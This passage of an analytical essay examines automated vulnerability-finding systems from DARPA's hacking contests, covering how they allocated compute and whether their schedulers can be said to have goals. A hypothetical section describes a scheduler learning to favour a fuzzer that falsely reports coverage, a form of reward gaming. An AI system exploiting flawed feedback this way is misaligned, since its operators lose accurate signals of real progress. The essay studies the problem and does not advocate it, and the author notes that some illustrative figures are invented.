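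Buttercup and RoboDuck may have stopped because they ran out of disk space. A Wireshark target in the third phase produced 47 harnesses of about 20.9 gigabytes each, or nearly a terabyte in total. Zhang and colleagues consider this the most likely trigger for both failures but couldn't confirm it. RoboDuck's records also include model activity on phase-one targets during phase three, so it apparently hadn't cleared away old work. Leftover work could waste resources and make a crash more likely.

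Team Atlanta gave each target its own manager, which helped with both allocation and reliability. If this design helped Atlantis win, the benefit may have come more from containing crashes than from dividing the budget well.

Atlantis silently failed on every target from the Java library POI, which contained seven planted flaws. It also nearly entered the final with a worse fault. It skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path to avoid patching the test harnesses. Team Atlanta discovered in the last integration test that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names, so the rule could have blocked patching altogether.

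The names used in the final did not contain the word. If they had, and the team had missed the problem, Atlantis would have lost nearly all of its points for patches and pairings and finished sixth with about 86 points, however well its managers had divided the budget. Team Atlanta's first lesson from the contest was to put robustness ahead of everything else.

The practice rounds probably removed some of the worst allocation faults before they could affect the scores. *Two-year Recap* (lkmidas, 2025) describes several in BugBuster, which lkmidas helped build. In the first round, its fuzzers produced crashes faster than other components could check them, and they saved so many inputs that some of the fuzzers stopped working. In the second, the components that wrote patches and generated inputs hit the model companies' rate limits. The team then had to decide how to divide model use between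 components and how many copies of each to run. It also switched from a fixed number of machines to one that could change during the run. The final shows little about how a badly allocated system would have done, because the teams had already fixed many of the faults they could see.

### Mayhem's inactive rounds

The Cyber Grand Challenge is even weaker evidence that allocation decided the winner. Mayhem won with 270,042 points although it did nothing useful for about the last 30 of the 96 rounds. According to fuzyll (2016), who analysed DARPA's scoring data, Mayhem was taking too long to receive data from the contest.

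The same analysis estimates what an inactive system would have scored. A team that left a program alone earned 200 points for it in a round if nobody exploited the program, and 100 if somebody did. fuzyll assumed that any exploit that succeeded in a round would also have worked against the inactive system.

| System | Total points | Difference from the inactive system |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | +11,542 |
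| Xandra | 262,036 | +3,536 |
| Inactive system (estimate) | 258,500 | 0 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | −4,048 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | −6,741 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | −10,966 |
| Jima | 246,437 | −12,063 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | −22,252 |

A team that installed no software could therefore have come third and won $750,000. Five of the seven finalists did worse, probably because they lost points by patching.

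Mayhem built its whole lead over the inactive system in the first 37 rounds. It was 11,927 points ahead by then, and it lost 385 of those points over the remaining 58 rounds. From round 71 to round 94 it scored exactly what an inactive system would have. Mayhem may have allocated its processors very well in the early rounds, but nothing it did with them later improved its result.

The estimate for the inactive system is probably too high. Some exploits may have failed because every rival had patched the program, and fuzyll points out that they could still have worked against a team that never patched. Each such case would take 100 points off the estimate. The estimate already assumes 259 successful attacks, one for each program in each round when somebody had a working exploit. The inactive system's third place is fairly fragile, because another 41 successful attacks would drop it below Mechanical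 Phish. It would take 116 more than the assumed 259 to drop it below Mayhem's score minus twice its lead. No correction of this kind would change the order of the real finalists.

Processor time may also have been less scarce than the contest rules suggested. fuzyll found that most rounds scored only 15 programs, half the permitted maximum, so an even split would give each program about 85 cores instead of 43.

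### How to isolate the scheduler's effect

Measuring a scheduler's contribution takes an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system and keeps the rest the same. For Atlantis, the experiment could compare the original scheduler with an equal split and a random split of the same total budget, keeping the fuzzers, models, patching agents, submission rules and targets unchanged.

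A fourth version could use advance knowledge of which harnesses contain flaws to send most of the work to them. If it barely beat the equal split, no scheduler could have gained much by choosing harnesses better. If it did far better, a good scheduler could matter, and the original's score would show how much of the possible gain it achieved.

Each version would need several runs, because fuzzers and language models give different results each time. The researchers would also have to record scheduler crashes separately. Otherwise a scheduler that made good choices could lose to a worse one because it overloaded a machine and crashed on Wireshark.

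Zhang and colleagues list the lack of an ablation among their study's limitations, citing the cost of the models and the difficulty of moving such different systems onto one platform. The cost is a plausible obstacle, since three runs of each of the four versions would cost about $1.2 million at Atlantis's spending in the final. A smaller set of targets would be cheaper, but it would have to include several open at once, or there would be little to schedule.

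The platform that Chin and colleagues built would help, because it can limit each system to a fixed amount of processing power, memory and model spending. This allows a fair comparison between a system that needs $50 to get a result and one that needs $500. But two complete systems also differ in their fuzzers and agents, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of their schedulers. To do that, researchers would have to swap the scheduler inside one system.

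The closest published experiments follow this pattern on a smaller scale. Shi and colleagues compared BandFuzz with random choice, but BandFuzz only chose which fuzzer to run next. *R³-Bench* includes a similar experiment outside security, on problems in mathematics, abstract reasoning and code. It added two different scheduling rules and kept the model, problems, budget, tools and final marking the same. An experiment on cyber reasoning systems would need the same controls, with proofs and correct patches as the measure of success.

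## Does a scheduler pass the tests for having a goal?

Whether a scheduler passes depends on its design and on the test. A fixed quota shows little sign of a goal, although it can wrongly score high on one published measure. A bandit algorithm passes most tests, but only for a narrow goal such as reaching new code. A scheduler that predicts the effects of its allocations is the strongest candidate for having a goal, provided it keeps learning during the run.

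*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that there is no established method for deciding which systems have goals. Four published tests are useful here, but none mentions cyber reasoning systems, and nobody seems to have applied them to one. The applications below are therefore new, and most of their numbers are invented. The examples are the fixed percentages that Atlantis used to split its model budget, the bandit algorithm BandFuzz, and schedulers that make predictions, such as CAROL.

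### Dennett's intentional stance

All four tests draw on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe and want, then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants.

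Dennett thinks a system really has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by taking the intentional stance towards it. This test seems too broad, since a lectern behaves as if it wanted to stay where it is. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put, so attributing desires to it adds no predictive power.

Atlantis's quota is rather like the lectern. Anyone who knows the percentages can calculate that patching gets $225 of a $900 budget, and saying that the quota "wants" good patches doesn't help them predict anything more.

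BandFuzz is different because its next choice depends on random draws. An observer who assumes that it favours whichever fuzzer is reaching the most new code can predict roughly how it will divide an afternoon's computing time among the fuzzers, without knowing how the algorithm works. Dennett accepts loose predictions like this. It may be easy to predict that a stock trader won't buy utilities today, even though nobody can predict the trader's exact deals.

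The remaining question is how much of a goal BandFuzz has. Dennett points out that a thermostat's control mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "beliefs" are barely about temperature. He then imagines giving it a way to see people shivering, some facts about the climate in Winnipeg, and the ability to shop around for fuel. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating. Dennett sees these as differences of degree, with no point at which the thermostat becomes a believer.

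On this scale BandFuzz is close to the simple thermostat, because the same algorithm could choose between slot machines. CAROL's 15 signals tie it a little more closely to fuzzing. FUZZBUSTER, which factored in deadlines and when people would next use each application, probably ranks higher than both.

One objection is that the usefulness of the intentional stance depends on who is using it. An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to think about what it wants. Dennett replies by imagining Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body. They could predict the broker's exact finger movements but would miss that many different movements would have placed the same order. BandFuzz also has this kind of pattern, because many different sequences of random draws would give most of the running time to the same fuzzer.

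*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition: a goal should unify behaviour that no single mechanism explains. For example, an animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and no single chemical process accounts for exactly that set of behaviours. BandFuzz fails this condition because a single rule explains all its choices.

Meister, the scheduler in Mechanical Phish, is a harder case. It gave low priority to exploit jobs for unreliable crashes and to jobs for programs no longer in the game. These rules respond to different facts, and the goal of earning points explains both. But Shellphish wrote both rules to earn points, so the goal may have been Shellphish's rather than Meister's.

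### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a device by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. Starting from even odds, they compare how well the two kinds of description account for a system's behaviour:

chance that it is an agent = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

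M(agent) is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over a range of possible agents. M(device) is the same probability averaged over a range of possible devices.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it followed the walls, the device description fitted far better, though someone might have said it wanted to avoid walls. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then switched to another still counted as an agent if the calculation allowed for changes of goal.

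The same formulas work for a scheduler. Suppose it chooses between targets A and B ten times, each time with information about which is better. The device description is a two-entry table listing what the scheduler does when A is better and what it does when B is better. The agent description has a single goal, picking the better target, and an unknown error rate.

If each target is better five times and the scheduler picks the better one every time, the agent description gives its behaviour a probability of 1/11 and the device description gives it 1/36. The chance that the scheduler is an agent is therefore 77%. The agent description gives the higher probability because one goal covers both situations, while the device description needs a separate entry for each.

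Now suppose A is better eight times out of ten and the scheduler always picks A. It is right 80% of the time, but the chance that it is an agent is only 5%, because "pick A whatever happens" explains its choices perfectly.

The 77% depends on how the observer describes the device. If the table could include an entry such as "pick whichever target is ahead", the device would need only that one entry and the odds would be even. Orseau and colleagues describe the thermostat as "on the knife edge" for a similar reason, since "if it's cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". BandFuzz's rule is also short, so it is probably a borderline case too.

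A predicting scheduler could fall more clearly on the agent side. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Describing the network mechanically takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but its goal of winning at Go is easy to state. A scheduler built on a large neural network would be similar.

This advantage partly depends on which devices the observer considers. If any computer program counts as a device, then so do programs that work out the best action for a given goal. A device description then never needs to be much longer than the agent description, however complicated the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which reduces the problem.

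They also leave out the design stance, which is how an engineer would normally predict a scheduler. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) add in *Discovering Agents* that the method has little evidence to draw on when a system makes only a few simple choices, and that it uses only what a system actually did, so someone applying it could mistake luck for purpose. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water but isn't trying to stop it.

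### Would it adapt if its actions had different effects?

The rock would fail the test proposed by Kenton and colleagues, who define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

Their example is a mouse on ice. The mouse tries to go left or right, but has a 25% chance of slipping the other way. The cheese is usually on the right, so the mouse should try to go right. If the chance of slipping rose above 50%, it should try to go left. The mouse counts as an agent if it would make this change once it had a chance to learn about the ice.

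A thermostat fails the test because it would not adapt if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler. It would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold, making the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent.

For a scheduler, the equivalent change is to swap the targets' yields, so that an hour on B produces what an hour on A used to. Atlantis's fixed percentages fail the test because they would stay the same. A bandit would move its machines to B after enough failures on A, so it passes.

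A predictor passes only if it keeps learning, so a simple bandit can pass while a more sophisticated scheduler fails. Kenton and colleagues point out that a system trained by reinforcement learning usually stops adapting once training ends. A predictor trained before the contest and then frozen would have the same problem, because it would keep using signs that no longer pointed to flaws. RoboDuck's ranking of possible flaws may have worked like this. If the reports that its model labelled "unlikely" had turned out to be the real flaws, the ranking would presumably have stayed the same.

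The test can also help identify the goal. Kenton and colleagues distinguish what an agent values for its own sake from what it values only as a means to something else. To tell them apart, they cut a variable off from everything it affects and check whether the system still adapts to changes in that variable.

If reaching new code no longer helped to find flaws, BandFuzz would still favour the fuzzers that reached the most new code, because its reward doesn't depend on flaws. By this test, BandFuzz's goal is to reach new code, which its designers hoped would help to find flaws.

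The result depends on which variables the researcher includes in the model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If the model leaves out an agent's real goal, something that leads to the goal can look like the goal itself. The test also requires experiments that change the effects of a scheduler's actions to see how it responds, but each contest final ran once and nobody did such experiments.

### Scoring a choice between two targets

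In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) wanted to score goal-directedness rather than give a yes-or-no answer. They also objected that Kenton and colleagues' method requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms". Under that method, the same mouse counts as an agent only when those variables are labelled.

Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It compares two predictions of a system's choices, one that assumes the system is pursuing a particular goal and one that guesses at random. Since real systems make mistakes, the first prediction comes from a set of models with different levels of success at the goal. Each model behaves as randomly as its level of success allows, and MEG uses whichever one predicts best. For a single choice:

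MEG = average of ln(probability the best model gave to the actual choice) − ln(1 / number of options)

Suppose again that a scheduler can see which of two targets is better, and that each is better half the time. If it always picks the better one, the best model gives every choice a probability of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. A random guess gives ln(1/2), or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.69 (ln 2), which is the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

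If the scheduler is right 80% of the time, the best model gives the better target a probability of 0.8:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

The score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19, the same as MacDermott and colleagues calculate for a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. A scheduler that picks randomly scores 0.

Scores add up over a series of choices and can be higher when there are more options. One choice among eight targets can score up to ln 8, or about 2.08. Comparing schedulers therefore makes sense only on the same problem.

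A fixed rule can get a misleading score. If target A is better 80% of the time, a rule that always picks A scores 0.19, the same as a scheduler that monitors both targets and sometimes picks the wrong one. If A is always better, the rule scores 0.69.

The problem is worse if the researcher assumes that the rule has no information about which target is better. MEG then compares the rule only with other policies that lack this information, and always picking A is the best of those. The rule scores 0.69 even if A is better only 51% of the time.

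The table compares MEG with Orseau and colleagues' test for ten choices, assuming that the scheduler can see which target is better.

| Behaviour | Times A was better | Right choices | MEG per choice | Chance that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better target | 5 | 10 | 0.69 | 77% |
| Always picks A | 10 | 10 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Picks the better target, with one mistake for each | 5 | 8 | 0.19 | 65% |
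| Always picks A | 8 | 8 | 0.19 | 5% |
| Right three times when A is better and twice when B is | 5 | 5 | 0 | 56% |

MEG gives the two schedulers with eight right choices the same score, while Orseau and colleagues' test separates them clearly. But ten choices give their test little evidence to work with, and it gives 56% even to the scheduler that was right only half the time. With a hundred right choices, fifty for each target, the 77% would rise to 96%.

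Changing the conditions would also expose the fixed rule. Suppose B becomes the better target 80% of the time. A bandit that learned this and was still right 80% of the time would keep its score of 0.19. The fixed rule would be right only 20% of the time but would also score 0.19, because MEG counts reliable failure as evidence of a goal too. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance, in which case the fixed rule would score −0.19. They suggest that testing a system under changed conditions might solve this kind of problem, but leave it to future work.

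The score also depends on how hard the goal is. In one of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments, a simulated agent had to reach a goal area while avoiding a cliff. The score for the best possible behaviour fell from 37.8 to 16.8 when the goal area grew from one square to three. An easy goal can be reached in many ways, so success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. Similarly, a scheduler that sends machines to targets full of easy flaws may do well even if its choices are only weakly directed at a goal.

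A bigger weakness is that somebody has to choose which goal to test. Any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. For example, Atlantis's quota would get the maximum score for the goal of giving patching 25% of the money.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, the system is at least as goal-directed towards that step as towards the outcome. A scheduler in the AI Cyber Challenge could affect its team's points only through what the team's system submitted and when. It would therefore be at least as goal-directed towards making certain submissions as towards earning points.

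### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples is a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Wandering at random is then as good as any other strategy, so we can't tell from the mouse's behaviour whether it wants cheese. Likewise, a scheduler working on a target with no flaws would score zero for finding flaws, however well it chose its harnesses.

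Another question is how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just not to be hungry. A scheduler's choices might fit the goals of reaching new code, finding flaws, earning points and winning the contest almost equally well. These goals would lead to different choices only in unusual situations, such as when a team is so far ahead that more points wouldn't affect whether it wins.

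Rajcic and Søgaard's third problem is that agents affect one another. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, the value of patching a program depended on whether a rival would attack it, and the rival's best choice could depend on the patch. They argue that the calculations quickly become impractical once each agent has to take account of the others.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They say that any judgement about agency depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° can be described as having the goal of doing so. To rule this out, the observer needs a further principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.

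Some descriptions are still better than others. Dennett accepts that people choose whether to take the intentional stance, but says that whether the stance succeeds is an objective fact. Asking what a scheduler would do in new conditions is more useful than arguing about the word "goal".

### Changing the contest

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should evaluate AI agents by changing their conditions and observing what they do, as behavioural scientists do with other systems. Three such changes would be particularly useful for testing a scheduler.

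Suppose the organisers change the scoring rule halfway through the run so that patches no longer earn points. Atlantis's quota would still reserve 25% of the model budget for patching. BandFuzz would also carry on as before, because its reward comes from code coverage. This would show that BandFuzz's goal isn't points, though it could still have another goal. A predictor that used the scoring formula to value each job would stop patching as soon as it received the new values.

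A change to the scoring would be revealing only if it altered the best choice. In the earlier example with invented chances of success, an hour of patching was worth 5.25 points and an hour of fuzzing target A was worth 0.70. If the organisers swapped the values of proofs and patches, patching would fall to 3.15 points and fuzzing would rise to 0.84. Patching would still be the better choice, so even a scheduler that pursued only points should carry on as before. Kenton and colleagues' method also requires a change large enough to alter the best policy.

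If a target stopped yielding finds, a fixed quota would keep reserving the same share of compute for it. A bandit would shift compute to other targets after a delay, which was 16 failed machine-hours in the earlier example. A predictor might shift sooner if it detected signs that the fuzzer was stuck, or keep going if it predicted that a new input would let the fuzzer reach more of the program.

Leaving an unproductive target isn't enough to show that a scheduler has a goal, because a fixed rule could drop any target after two hours without results. A researcher could test for this by making the other targets worse than the one it left. The fixed rule would still leave, but a bandit or predictor should return once it has evidence that the alternatives are worse.

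**The scheduler can change its own inputs.** There is no record of a contest scheduler doing this, but one might. Suppose one of BandFuzz's ten fuzzers had a fault that made it report new code it hadn't reached. That fuzzer would earn the highest reward, so BandFuzz would learn to run it most of the time, without needing to identify the fault. A quota would be unaffected because it doesn't use results.

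A more capable scheduler that makes predictions could be either more or less vulnerable to this problem, depending on what it predicts. If it predicted reported coverage, it would prefer the faulty fuzzer, perhaps even before running it, whereas a scheduler that predicted how many flaws the organisers would confirm would have no reason to run a fuzzer whose reports were false.

### The case for the scheduler

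The best argument for locating goals in the scheduler is that it can compare different uses of the same resources. A fuzzer working on program A has no information about program B, but a scheduler can estimate whether a machine would be better used to fuzz A, fuzz B or patch a known flaw, and it can revise that estimate whenever something changes during the run. If goal-directedness means choosing actions for their expected results, the scheduler is an obvious place to find it.

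Designs for other AI systems give orchestrators a similar role. In *LIFE* (2026), a proposed framework for AI agents, the orchestrator manages budgets for model calls and decides when to "stop, escalate, or prioritize competing objectives". In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator hands out subtasks to other agents and can learn from experience. Its objective, which combines success at the whole task with a penalty for cost, is a clear example of a goal built into the part that allocates resources.

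The contest schedulers did little of this comparison. Atlantis had no known component that compared open targets, and neither Meister's known rules nor RoboDuck's ranking estimated how many points a job would earn. The designers had made most of the important comparisons before the run began.

A scheduler can also allocate resources without having a goal for the work that uses them. *From Craft to Constitution* (2025) compares some systems for managing AI agents to Kubernetes, because they coordinate the agents but don't govern the logic inside them. In Mechanical Phish, for example, Kubernetes had no information about exploits or points. Keeping machines busy might count as a goal, but not the one people mean when they ask what a cyber reasoning system is trying to do.

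The name of a component is therefore poor evidence. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that people should judge agency from patterns of behaviour over time, rather than from a single action or the presence of certain components. But behaviour can also mislead, and Arghal and colleagues point out that a system may fail because it lacks the ability to reach its goal rather than the goal itself. For instance, Kubernetes was slow to start Meister's jobs, so a record of which jobs ran would make Meister's choices look worse than they were.

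Arghal and colleagues recommend examining a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. To do this with a language model, they had to train separate programs to decode what it represented about a maze. An ordinary scheduler is much easier to examine, because a researcher can read the code and see which results affect its choices. BandFuzz, for example, has an explicit reward formula.

### The thermostat objection

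Many schedulers respond to feedback, but so do thermostats. Atlantis-C's rule for replacing a fuzzer that kept crashing didn't depend on whether the replacement did any better, even though the rule looks purposeful. Similarly, a heating thermostat connected to a cooler by mistake would keep the cooler running as the room got colder.

One response is to accept that thermostats have very simple goals, which Dennett would allow. Schedulers would then have goals too, but this conclusion would be much less interesting, because almost any control system would have goals in this sense.

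A better response is that some schedulers can learn what their choices do, while a thermostat only responds to the temperature. A bandit learns which choices lead to reward, and if their effects change, it can learn the new ones. On this view, Atlantis-C's replacement rule and BandFuzz differ in an important way, even though both use feedback.

Abel and colleagues' argument makes it difficult to call BandFuzz adaptive. Its method of learning never changes, so one could describe it as a single fixed rule that turns past results into the chance of selecting each fuzzer. Under that description, it is more complicated than the thermostat but no more adaptive. The description is accurate, but BandFuzz still behaves differently from a rule that ignores the fuzzers' results. If the best fuzzer became the worst, BandFuzz would eventually give it less time, and such a rule would not.

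### Goals without plans or ambitions

Passing these tests doesn't make a scheduler an agent in a strong sense. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program that prefers winning to losing qualifies, though it has no aims beyond the game. The paper treats the agent's intelligence and its means of affecting the world as separate matters.

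Other definitions require more. Kenton and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's, which lists self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) divides goal-directed behaviour into intentionality, goal complexity, execution, resilience and adaptation. BandFuzz adapts fairly well, but its goal is very simple and it has nothing like self-awareness.

A system can pursue a goal without a long-range plan. BandFuzz plans only its next choice of fuzzer, yet it would pass Kenton and colleagues' test. Atlantis's budget percentages applied to the whole final, but they would fail the test, and Team Atlanta did the long-range planning behind them.

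A goal can also be narrow. BandFuzz could choose among ten fuzzers, but it couldn't rent another machine or pick a different program to test. If its designers let it spend money on machines, its goal would be the same and no stronger, but a mistake in the reward could do more damage.

A system can also pursue a goal without being able to change it. A thermostat's owner sets the temperature, and a bandit's designers choose its reward. BandFuzz keeps learning which fuzzers are doing well, but the formula that defines "doing well" stays the same until a person edits the code.

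## Could the goals lie in another part of the system, or outside it?

The designers have the strongest claim to the goals, since they decided what their systems should value and wrote it into the code. But nobody could change the software during a final, so the designers' goals don't explain every choice it made then. In the AI Cyber Challenge, worker agents made the most flexible choices, but only within tasks that other code assigned.

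### What a RoboDuck agent chose for itself

Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) follows several of RoboDuck's agents through logs of test runs. One agent had to crash FreeRDP, software for controlling a computer remotely. The agent started with a report from the static-analysis tool Infer that gave little more than a function, a line number and the words "Integer Overflow". An integer overflow happens when the result of a calculation doesn't fit in the memory set aside for it.

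The agent first asked a sub-agent, a second language model that handles narrower questions, to explain the flaw and find a harness that could reach it. It then requested the code that puts input into that harness's format. Before trying to cause the overflow, it noted that the full connection message would be hard to build by hand, so it looked for test cases it could modify. That failed, so it tried a minimal input to see what would happen. Some of its questions got no answer because the sub-agent ran out of turns, and the agent usually then asked something simpler or more specific. Another sub-agent ran a debugger and reported that FreeRDP was rejecting the input early because an identifier was missing. After about 40 minutes and $4.25 of model calls, the agent had a working proof.

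Many hours of fuzzing on many cores had never found this flaw. RoboDuck spotted it in several test runs but rarely managed to trigger it, so this log shows one of its better attempts.

An agent working on Tika, a tool that extracts metadata and text from files, changed its approach more drastically. Its task was to trigger a flaw with a zip file, but Tika handled zip files safely. After repeated failures, the agent switched to a different harness and a tar file, another type of archive, and its first attempt with them worked. It had found another way to pursue the same goal, which is one of the clearest signs of goal-directed behaviour in any of these systems.

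Theori's engineers had still decided a good deal in advance. Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) compares an agent's task to a maze in which most paths are dead ends, which the developers tried to remove. A model with an ordinary command line might search the Linux source code for "main" and receive nine megabytes of text. RoboDuck's source-reading agent instead had tools for looking up a definition, listing references or reading about 50 lines. The agent that wrote proofs couldn't read the source code directly and had to send its questions to another agent.

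Some of the agents' apparent initiative also came from the developers. If an agent's proofs kept failing, the software inserted a message instructing it to consider three hypotheses and test each one with a debugger. If a model ran too long, the software instructed it to terminate. Anyone who saw only the agent's next steps could think it had chosen them itself.

The agent didn't always determine when it had succeeded, either. In another log, an agent crashed FreeRDP through a backdoor that the organisers had planted. The crash produced about 60 kilobytes of output, too much to pass to the model, so the agent received an error message with a suggestion to try another approach. Meanwhile, the surrounding code detected the crash, saved the input and stopped the agent, which never received confirmation that it had done what it set out to do.

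A RoboDuck agent therefore had a lot of freedom over how to reach its goal but very little over which goal to pursue. It didn't choose FreeRDP or the flaw, or decide whether to submit the proof. Much like one of Drexler's bounded services, it had a goal that lasted for one task, and it didn't need information about whether the team was winning.

### Buttercup's fixed steps

Buttercup gave its models fewer choices. Its orchestrator removed duplicate proofs and passed each distinct crash to a group of seven patching agents, according to Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025).

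According to Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), the flow of data between these agents was mostly deterministic, so ordinary code largely determined which agent worked next, but a model decided how to recover from errors. The models would therefore decide little beyond the wording of the patch when a flaw was easy, and more when it was hard, because more would go wrong.

Both designs did well, so a cyber reasoning system can succeed without very independent workers. The scores don't show which design was better, because RoboDuck finished behind Buttercup only because of its accuracy penalties. The idea that the goals lie in the worker agents fits RoboDuck better than Buttercup, and it hardly fits Mechanical Phish, whose Workers ran conventional tools.

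### Deciding when to submit

In Mechanical Phish, Scriba looked at test results for exploits and patches, then decided which to send to the organisers and when. Shellphish's article in Phrack gives Scriba's rules. Scriba sent exploits as early and as often as possible. Before patching a program, it checked in the program's second round whether Mechanical Phish had an exploit ready. If not, Scriba submitted the best available patch immediately. If so, it waited one round, because a patch would have stopped the team's own exploit from running against that program for a round. After a patch went live, Scriba monitored the program's performance. If it fell below a threshold, Scriba restored the original program and never patched it again.

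If agency means acting on the world, Scriba's decisions were arguably closer to it than Meister's. Scriba chose actions such as patching, which changes a program that other systems are using and attacking, while Meister only chose preparations such as fuzzing, which leaves the contest unchanged.

But Scriba's timing depended on an estimate that it couldn't revise. A patch lost the team 200 points if nobody was exploiting the program, and saved 100 points for every later round in which somebody otherwise would have. Patching in advance therefore had to prevent two rounds of exploitation to break even. Shellphish assumed that rivals would exploit about 70% of the programs, so a patch that worked perfectly would be worthwhile if a typical attack lasted about three rounds. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) reports that the finalists exploited only 20 of the 82 programs. At that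 rate, a typical attack would have had to last more than eight rounds to justify patching in advance.

Shellphish estimates that it lost about 17,000 points in the rounds immediately after its patches. It calculates that Mechanical Phish would have finished second if it had never patched, and first, with 271,506 points, if it had patched only after launching its own exploit. Scriba applied the original rule throughout the final because it had no way to reassess the 70% figure.

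The AI Cyber Challenge posed a different timing problem. All seven finalists submitted new proofs as soon as they could, since a correct duplicate didn't reduce accuracy. Submitting a patch for a suspected flaw that the system hadn't proved was riskier, because a wrong patch did reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that three systems could write such patches, but all three held them back. The table shows the maximum score for one of these patches on a six-hour target.

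| System | When it could submit a patch without a proof | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| RoboDuck | After at least 45 minutes, depending on how its patches with proofs had done | 5.6 |
| FuzzingBrain | After half the time had passed | 4.5 |
| Lacrosse | 30 minutes before the deadline | 3.3 |

Waiting gave the rest of the system time to find a proof that it could use to test the patch. Lacrosse gave up nearly half of a patch's six points to wait, while RoboDuck might give up less than half a point.

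Trail of Bits, which based its account on interviews and hadn't seen the code, believed RoboDuck could submit up to two unproven patches for every patch with a proof. The accuracy penalty may explain the limit. If a proof and its patch are right but two unproven patches are wrong, half of the submissions are accurate, and the team loses about 6% of its points for that target. With four wrong patches, it would lose about 20%. Team Atlanta avoided the problem by disabling unproven patches before the final.

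Control over submissions isn't enough to make a component an agent. An alarm clock also acts on the world at a set time, and Lacrosse's rule was not much more sophisticated. RoboDuck's rule is a better candidate because it depended on how earlier patches had performed. But the submission rules could only choose among findings that other parts had produced.

Allocation and submission also aren't always handled by separate components. In Atlantis, the manager that divided up a target's machines and model budget also submitted the results, according to Team Atlanta. It makes little sense to ask whether the scheduler or the submission component had the goal when they were the same program.

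### How contest points became code

Price and colleagues, who designed the scoring for the Cyber Grand Challenge, write that scoring algorithms "define the objective of a game" and drive competitors' strategies. Members of Team Atlanta who had worked on Crspy, one of the finalists, agree that the rules strongly influenced the results, and think they favoured systems that reacted to events and kept programs available over those that concentrated on fixing bugs.

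The delayed patches show how this can happen. In the semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw that its own system had proved. The organisers thought this was unfair to systems that were good at patching but poor at finding flaws. In the final, they tested each patch against every team's proofs, so a team could earn points for patching a flaw it hadn't proved. Engineers on three teams worked out when the risk of submitting such a patch was worth taking, and coded a delay. The software could wait 45 minutes without representing any of these reasons.

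The budget similarly influenced the designs, because spending it did not affect the score. RoboDuck assigned three agents to each proof to save time. If the two extra agents cost $8.50 and made the patch ready 20 minutes sooner, they would gain about 0.17 points on a six-hour target and be worth using. If DARPA had deducted a point for every $25 a team spent, they would have lost the team 0.34 points, and one agent would have been better. But RoboDuck would presumably have kept launching three until Theori changed the code, because nothing in Theori's description suggests that RoboDuck weighed dollars against points. DARPA did give Theori an award for spending the least per patched flaw, but the award did not count toward the score.

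Team Atlanta listed making the most of its cloud and model credit among its main infrastructure goals, but its system, Atlantis, left much of the model credit unspent. Using the credit was the team's goal, and Atlantis had only the formulas and limits that the team hoped would achieve it.

The designers' purposes also explain some behaviour that would otherwise look like malice in a machine. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, one team's exploits scored and then entered an endless loop on the rival's server. The loop, which the team evidently included on purpose, used up processor time and could slow the rival's other programs.

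Designers' goals explain less about what happened within a run. Atlantis's builders wanted it to find flaws, but they couldn't have intended it to find that particular bug in SQLite3, because they hadn't known SQLite3 would be a target. Theori's engineers didn't choose the tar file either.

### The team and its software as one agent

Kenton and colleagues counted a thermostat and its design process as one agent. By the same reasoning, each team together with its software was the adaptive agent in these contests.

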